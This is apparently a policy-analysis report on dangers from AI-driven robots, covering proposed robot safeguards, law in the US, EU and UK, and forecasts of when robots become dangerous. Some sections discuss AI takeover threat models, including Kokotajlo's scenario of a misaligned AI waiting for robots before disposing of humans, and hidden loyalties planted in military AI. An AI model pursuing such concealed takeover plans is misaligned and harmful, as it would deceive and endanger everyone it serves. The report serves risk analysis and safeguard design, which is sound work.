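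Robots still need people to power and repair them, so technicians and power workers would have some of the ability to refuse that soldiers have now. This offers some protection today, but it will weaken as robots learn to repair and recharge one another. Such refusals also take time to have an effect, while seizing a capital might take only a day, and the plotters could prepare charged robots and spare parts in advance.

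The rest of the government is also unlikely to let one person control the whole force. Ministers, judges and rival generals have reasons to ask who can command the robots, and they have time to do so, because no country has replaced most of its soldiers with robots. But a government that believes a rival country is automating its forces may skip checks on who can command the robots in order to keep up.

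Finally, a new ruler couldn't run a country by force alone. Like an AI that had taken control, the ruler would remain vulnerable to strikes and revolts until machines could do most of the work. But the AI that replaced soldiers might soon replace many officials too.

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through the whole force. It also wants AI companies to audit their systems for such loyalties and share access to their strongest models. These measures cost money, and robots from different suppliers may not work well together.

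### What each safeguard costs

Vermeer and colleagues list possible rules for robots as examples to be weighed case by case. Some of the drawbacks in the table are theirs, and others follow from how robots work.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, movement and torque | Serious injury from a single robot | Slower work, and some jobs become impossible |
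| Less onboard compute | A powerful AI running on a robot that nobody can reach over a network | The robot depends on its link |
| Updates only by wire, at an approved charger | Someone changing the software while the robot is working | Urgent fixes wait until the robot docks |
| Encrypted control links for authorized people only | Outsiders giving orders | Whoever holds the keys controls the fleet |
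| Safe shutdown by radio | A hijacked or faulty robot carrying on | An attacker who gets the signal can disable useful robots |
| Signals that keep robots away from certain sites | Attacks on refineries, aircraft and crowds | Extra equipment at every site, and false signals could block robots |
| Bans on some combinations of abilities | The worst attacks | Loss of the most useful robots |

Speed limits work well because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. Halving a humanoid's walking speed cuts the energy from 30 joules to 7.5. Torque is harder to limit, since a robot that can lift an elderly person out of bed is strong enough to injure one. Neither limit helps if the robot falls over. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose center of mass drops 80 centimeters releases about 470 joules, so cutting its power to shut it down could hurt someone standing next to it. Vermeer and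 colleagues suggest that a robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair, but it must be working fairly well to do all that.

Regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on onboard compute as models shrink. Suppose they allowed 128 GB of memory today, and capability per parameter then doubled every six months. To prevent robots from running more capable models than they can today, regulators would have to cut the limit to 2 GB within three years. Companies would object, since a robot bought under the old limit would become illegal or need new hardware.

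Requiring wired updates would probably cause less delay than it seems, because most robots return to a charger several times a day and would get an urgent fix within hours. The rule protects against someone who breaks in by radio, but someone who has broken into the company could still send a malicious update from its server, and that would reach the robots almost as quickly.

Several of the other proposals require robots to have receivers for authorized commands, shutdown and keep-away signals. Each receiver gives an attacker another way in, which is in tension with RAND's separate proposal to ban wireless reception from all but authorized sources. To limit that risk, the receivers would have to perform very few functions and accept only signed messages.

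Protection against attackers can also make a coup easier. A single set of keys keeps criminals out but gives whoever holds it control of the entire fleet. Requiring approval from two separate institutions, such as a ministry and a court, would reduce that danger but slow the response in an emergency. For shutdown, it makes more sense to let either institution stop the robots alone, because a plotter would then have to control both to keep them running.

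None of these measures should rely on the AI's own judgment. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as protected zones around people. A torque limit in the motor electronics would restrain a robot equally well whether it was hijacked, tricked or controlled by a hostile AI.

### RAND's doubts about enforcement

Vermeer and colleagues' strongest proposal is to ban armed, generally capable robots with human-level AI from all civilian use. They would also keep even simple robots out of places such as military command centers. But they think broad bans are rarely desirable or feasible, and that countries could adopt few restrictions, if any, without giving up some economic benefit.

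They expect a ban to be hard to agree on and hard to enforce. Governments and companies would first have to agree that it is necessary, even though the robots it covers would be among the most profitable. Criminals would ignore it. Law-abiding companies might design robots that meet its exact wording but defeat its purpose, for example by selling a robot without hands and letting another firm supply the hands. There would also be too many robots to inspect.

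Random inspection would be a reasonable way to supervise manufacturers but a poor way to catch attackers. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 robots out of a million. If a manufacturer has quietly broken the rules on one robot in every thousand, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those robots. If a terrorist group has modified 50 robots, the chance falls to 14%, even if the group registers its machines and lets inspectors in.

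That favors rules that manufacturers build into robots before selling them. RAND's researchers want governments to start now, while robot designs are still easy to change, and to create a dedicated authority like those for aviation.

### The law in mid-2025

Perlo and colleagues reviewed the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that it best covers machines with a narrow job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. US rules require drones to broadcast their identity and location. The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, explicitly covers machines whose behavior changes as they learn, and requires testing of features such as emergency stops.

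General-purpose robots fit these rules badly. Unlike a car, which stays on the road, a humanoid might work in a kitchen in the morning and a school in the afternoon. Under the EU regulation, a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space," a limit that is hard to apply to a robot sold as able to do anything. Perlo and colleagues also found that nobody had decided which regulator should certify such a robot. The laboratories that now test locks and materials aren't equipped to test an AI.

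Monitoring after sale was another gap. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety records for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, though a company that keeps its records for a year would satisfy both. The more serious problem is that the regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times but doesn't make clear who should do it or how.

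The review rated the rules on concentration of power as seriously lacking for ordinary robots, driverless cars and software agents. It also found no answer to whether robots should be allowed to build other robots. The rules it covered were mostly for civilian robots, so they would do little to prevent a coup by a country's own army.

### What has changed since

Europe has done the most, mainly through laws that cover many products besides robots. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report a security flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, the act will impose broader duties, including secure design and security updates. These duties would apply to a flaw like the one in Unitree's robots if the company sold the robots in the EU. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027.

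The Oxford Martin School warned that courts had not yet tested product liability and consumer law on AI robots, and that the blame might fall on the user, the maker of the robot's body or the developer of its AI model. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty update. The directive should give companies a reason to spend more on security, but compensation after a catastrophic attack does little to protect people from it.

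US restrictions on Chinese robots began with drones. A law of December 2023 barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would extend the federal purchasing ban to ground robots from China, including humanoids. RAND's researchers worry that Chinese suppliers could give Beijing a way to spy and carry out sabotage inside the United States. A purchasing ban would protect government buildings, but not the homes and warehouses where most robots would work. A broader ban would be expensive, because China makes almost all of the world's humanoids, and it would not address flaws in American robots.

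Safety standards for humanoids are less mature than those for factory arms. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people. Both come from a tradition of making machines safe by stopping them, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. In China, a committee under the industry ministry published a national framework for humanoid standards in 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The security requirements China adopts could affect more robots than any American or European rule because of its share of production.

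## Forecasts of when physical AI becomes a serious danger

The time governments have to write such rules depends on how soon robots could do serious harm. Researchers have been predicting for decades when capable robots would arrive, and the dates in some of the older predictions have now passed.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would be available for about $1,000 in the 2020s. He started from the retina, which detects edges or motion at about a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

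NVIDIA rates the Jetson T5000 at ten times that number, although its 4-bit operations are much simpler than the instructions Moravec counted. His forecast of computing speed has therefore held up well. He was too optimistic about memory, which he expected to grow in step with speed, as it always had. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's synapses, or 100,000 GB, but the T5000 has 128 GB.

Moravec's forecasts of what robots would do were much worse. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, he argued that robot bodies were already good enough and that only their computers limited them. He expected that by 2010, robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, using computers that ran 5 billion instructions a second. The T5000 is about 200,000 times as fast, yet in February 2026 robots still had significant limits at taking out the trash. He also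 forecast a robot with human intellectual abilities for 2040, which is too far off to judge yet.

Moravec was right about the order in which machines would gain skills. He compared computer progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, while robots still have difficulty working in kitchens. But fast enough hardware arrived long before the skills he expected to come with it. Likewise, we can't infer when robots will be good with their hands from the estimate that they could carry a model as capable as today's strongest by 2028 to 2030.

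### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. The table shows his own assessment from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which he wrote in mid-2026.

| A robot that can | Earliest date, set in 2018 | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
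|---|---|---|
| Carry a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Physically help elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Get around almost any US home | Lab 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No lab demonstration |
| Use generally available dexterous hands | 2030 | Still open |

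This is a better record than most, but predictions of this kind fail only if something happens before the predicted date, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing very distant dates. Brooks came close to failing once. He expected no driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks acknowledges that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this eight years before that date. He doesn't count it because people still help the cars remotely.

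That is a reasonable way to score a claim about full autonomy, but it is less useful for judging danger. A robot that occasionally asks a person for advice could still injure someone or take over much of a soldier's work.

Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. Some of his evidence has dated quickly. In January he listed short battery life and inability to recharge among humanoids' faults, but Boston Dynamics says Atlas can swap its own battery. In mid-2026 he complained that humanoid makers filmed their robots in "homes" that were movie sets. Two months later, Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes, although Brooks's criterion also requires a robot to handle steps.

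Brooks predicts that robots in use will remain far less dexterous than people over the decade to 2036, though he thinks robot hands may improve markedly. He also expects walking humanoids to stay unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.

Optimists have done worse. Brooks collected 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true. More recently, Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* argued that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability across general tasks. That looks very unlikely, since less than a month is left and Figure's result on three familiar chores was 56%.

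### The long road for driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long a mobile robot can take to get from a working prototype to ordinary use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Eight years later, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time. In 2012, Brooks rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars on a California freeway.

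Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, 39 years after that talk, but freeways are still a problem. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported in November 2026 that California had barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which had already stopped using freeways in May, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where the company says they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

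Brooks concludes that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. New ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes another 20 years or more to spread. He thinks a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, he replied that people always think their own time is different.

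Some of his own examples are faster. SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 rocket launches by 38% a year for eight years, which surprised him. In the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe, Germany launched more than 3,000 armed V-2 rockets, a weapon it had only just brought into service. Ukraine's drone guidance went from the first work to large-scale use in about three years.

Civilian products spread slowly partly because they have to be safe, profitable and reliable for years. A weapon or a hijacked robot can succeed without meeting those standards. The slow spread of driverless cars is therefore good evidence that robots will be slow to replace most workers, but much weaker evidence that they will be slow to become dangerous.

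### Metaculus forecasts

Epoch AI released a series of robotics questions in April 2026 with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions and scores their accuracy. The table shows the latest available forecasts for four of these questions and three similar ones from the site.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build a personal computer alone? | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
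| When can general-purpose robots build a small house alone? | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| Will an army use 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 | December 2026 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 | December 2026 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 | December 2026 |
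| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sell for under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
| When will a G-20 country field lethal weapons with no human in the loop? | May 2031 | 17 | 2025 |

The December values come from Metaculus. The first is from *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and the one on cheap robots is from *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

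These forecasts have an advantage over company targets because the forecasters have no product to sell. But most of the groups are small, and the same people may have answered several questions. The answers of forecasters who had already read Epoch's production study are also not independent of it.

The forecast date for robots building a house is surprisingly early. In February 2026, robot assembly of flat-pack furniture was still at the early research stage, so the forecast implies that robots will progress from that to building houses in about six and a half years. Driverless cars took much longer to make similar progress. The forecasters presumably expect AI to speed up robotics, as it has sped up programming.

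The military forecasts have moved in opposite directions. Metaculus put the chance for four-legged robots at 40% in June. Supply is not the obstacle, because 5,000 is only 6% of the four-legged robots that factories made in 2025. Forecasters doubt the robots' usefulness, because the machines struggle in mud and couldn't hide from Russian forces in an early Ukrainian trial.

The estimated chance of a million ground robots, which Metaculus put at 30% in August, has since fallen to 25%. Ukraine deployed about 15,000 in 2025 and expected to deploy 30,000 in 2026. Doubling every year would bring that to 480,000 in 2030. Reaching a million by then would require doubling every nine and a half months, so 25% seems reasonable.

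### Bank forecasts

Banks forecast how many robots will be sold, but these forecasts give little information about what the robots can do. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Bank of America expected shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year in China alone by 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

Both forecasts assume that growth will slow sharply. Bank of America's numbers imply a doubling time of about 13 months. Morgan Stanley's imply about 15 months, assuming Chinese companies make nearly all of the roughly 54,000 humanoids that Counterpoint's figures suggest for 2026. If output instead kept doubling every six months, factories would make almost 14 million humanoids in 2030, above the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a jump in demand.

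The banks have often revised their forecasts. Morgan Stanley began 2026 by predicting 14,000 humanoids in China that year, doubled the figure, and then raised it again by June. In January 2024, Goldman Sachs (2024) quadrupled its forecast for 2035 to 1.4 million, a year after making it. Bank of America now expects nearly that many in 2030.

Other forecasts have been too high. Karen Li, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, started from about 10,000 humanoids a year and expected output to grow tenfold in each of the next few years, but it will probably grow only three- or fourfold in 2026. J.P. Morgan Private Bank said three Chinese makers were on track to produce more than 100,000 humanoids that year. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months, so those three companies would have to ship over 60,000 in the last quarter.

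Banks also have an interest in the industry's growth, because they sell investments in these companies and may hope to win them as clients. Goldman's report included a standard warning that the bank might have a conflict of interest. This interest is a reason to check banks' forecasts against actual shipments, though it doesn't explain why the forecasts have so often been too low.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

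*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has the fastest well-known timeline. In it, AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of thinking. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project. He explained his reasoning about robots to Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

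Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months of superintelligence. A superintelligent AI should learn to steer a robot at least as quickly as a person would, and it could do so from a data center, using prototypes like those that already exist. Manufacturing the robots is harder. He thinks the AI's owner would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots for factories, mines and construction sites, since cars and robots use similar parts.

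At first, millions of people would do most of the work under the AI's direction, as in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Kokotajlo thinks this could go about five times as fast as US industrial mobilization in the Second World War. Governments and companies would push for speed, because whoever built such an economy first would gain an enormous economic and military advantage. Growth would speed up further as robots took over the work. Kokotajlo points out that grass can double in weeks and algae in hours, so a robot economy might eventually double as quickly. However, Binder's energy calculations make a doubling time of hours very hard to believe.

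The claim about months can be checked against wartime output. US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, doubling about every eight months. Growth five times faster would mean doubling every 1.6 months. At that rate, going from 54,000 humanoids a year to 10 million, for example, would take about 12 months, compared with five years at the wartime rate. Converting a car plant has usually taken 6 to 10 months, and the supply of precision gears would have to grow as quickly as humanoid production. A year or two after superintelligence is therefore easier to defend than a few months, but even that depends on the fivefold speedup, which has no precedent.

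The date also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he published the scenario and 2029 by the time of the interview. He attributed the change mainly to a better forecasting model, but also to two studies by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. One found that AI could complete coding tasks about an hour long, and that this length was doubling every six months. The other found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, although they believed they were faster.

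Later evidence favors earlier dates. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could complete some tasks that take people up to 27 hours. These are mostly software tasks, so the results are much more direct evidence about when superintelligence will arrive than about how long robots will take to build.

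Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that AI takes over and people die out, because the AI could pursue its goals better without them. Such an AI has good reason to wait for robots, because if it killed the people who maintain its hardware before robots could replace them, it would soon shut down too. It also loses little by waiting, as long as people don't recognize the danger and keep building robots for it. The months before robots can replace workers would therefore be people's last chance to stop the AI by refusing to work, but they might see only an economic boom.

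### Four levels of danger

These forecasts describe different events, and most of them aren't about danger. The table lists what robots would need to cause four kinds of harm. Its numbers are rough judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | Hijacked fleet, local harm | Mass-casualty attack | Force that replaces soldiers | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Moving, pushing or driving | Coordinated action against a defended target | Patrolling, searching buildings and using force for weeks | Every job in mining, industry, power and repair |
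| Numbers | One to hundreds | Hundreds to thousands | Tens of thousands or more | Probably many millions |
| Onboard compute | Whatever the robot already has | Enough to continue if someone cuts the link | A capable model on each robot | Little, if the AI's data centers keep running |
| Energy independence | None, since one charge is enough | None, since one charge is enough | Its own chargers, spare batteries and repairs | Complete, including power stations and the grid |
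| Missing in late 2026 | Very little | Control of enough machines, and reliable coordination | Reliable ground robots, and repair without people | Nearly everything |
| Published dates | Already possible | None in RAND's study | Early signs between 2029 and 2037 | Early 2030s to the 2070s, or never |

Local harm is already possible, because the 2025 Unitree flaw would have let an attacker take control of a robot. The damage is limited mainly by how few capable robots work near people, and this limit weakens as more robots are shipped.

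Mass-casualty attacks would probably rely more on driverless vehicles and large drones than on humanoids, so knowing when robots will have humanlike hands would hardly help predict this danger.

The dates for robot forces come from the 2025 Metaculus question on lethal weapons with no human in the loop. The middle half of the predictions runs from April 2029 to July 2037. But one autonomous drone would be enough to settle the question, and an army could use 5,000 four-legged robots just to carry supplies. A force that could replace soldiers would need far more than either, so it will probably come later than both.

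The earliest forecast for self-sufficient AI follows from Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence. The latest is Lee's median of 50 years, given in a debate with Cotra, whose own median of under ten years is much closer to the earliest forecast.

### Why the slowest condition sets the date

Each level requires all of its conditions at once, so the danger begins when the last one arrives:

date of danger = latest of (skill, numbers, onboard compute, energy independence)

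Suppose a robot force would have enough onboard compute in 2029, enough machines in 2031, enough skill in 2033, and the ability to power and repair itself in 2035. It could replace soldiers in 2035, when it met the last of these requirements. Better processors in 2027 would not bring that date forward, and a rule that delayed onboard compute until 2034 would not push it back. A rule that kept robots dependent on human repair until 2040 would delay it by five years.

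In practice each date is uncertain, and people often multiply the probabilities to find the chance that every condition is met. This is correct only if the conditions are independent. In general, for conditions A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If one event makes another more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that both happen. The conditions for dangerous robots share several causes. For example, better AI could improve robots' skills, shrink the models they run onboard, design factories and diagnose broken joints. Skilled robots would also attract the investment needed to build more of them.

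A single disruption can also delay several developments at once. Metaculus forecasters expect Chinese companies to supply about 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. A war or trade embargo that cut off those parts would reduce the number of robots outside China, so companies there would collect less of the data that improves robots' skills.

A power failure that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025 was a small example of a shared cause. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal but sometimes asked a person to confirm what to do. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that the staff fell behind and cars blocked intersections. Such a backlog would have seemed almost impossible if each car's request were treated as an independent event.

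The next illustration uses invented probabilities to estimate the chance that a robot force could replace a large country's soldiers by the end of 2035. It assumes a 40% chance of fast AI progress, meaning that AI soon automates most research and engineering. It also assumes that the four conditions are independent once the pace of progress is known.

| Condition met by the end of 2035 | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall |
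|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Numbers | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Onboard compute | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Energy and repair | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 32% | 0.3% | 13% |

Multiplying the four overall probabilities would give 4%, about a third of the correct answer. The answer can't exceed 30%, the probability of the least likely condition, however closely the four are connected.

Almost all of the 13% comes from the case where progress is fast. Making onboard compute certain in both cases would raise the total only to 14%, while raising the chance of fast progress from 40% to 60% would bring it to 19%. With these numbers, a forecaster would learn more from evidence about the overall pace of AI progress than from the release of a new robot processor.
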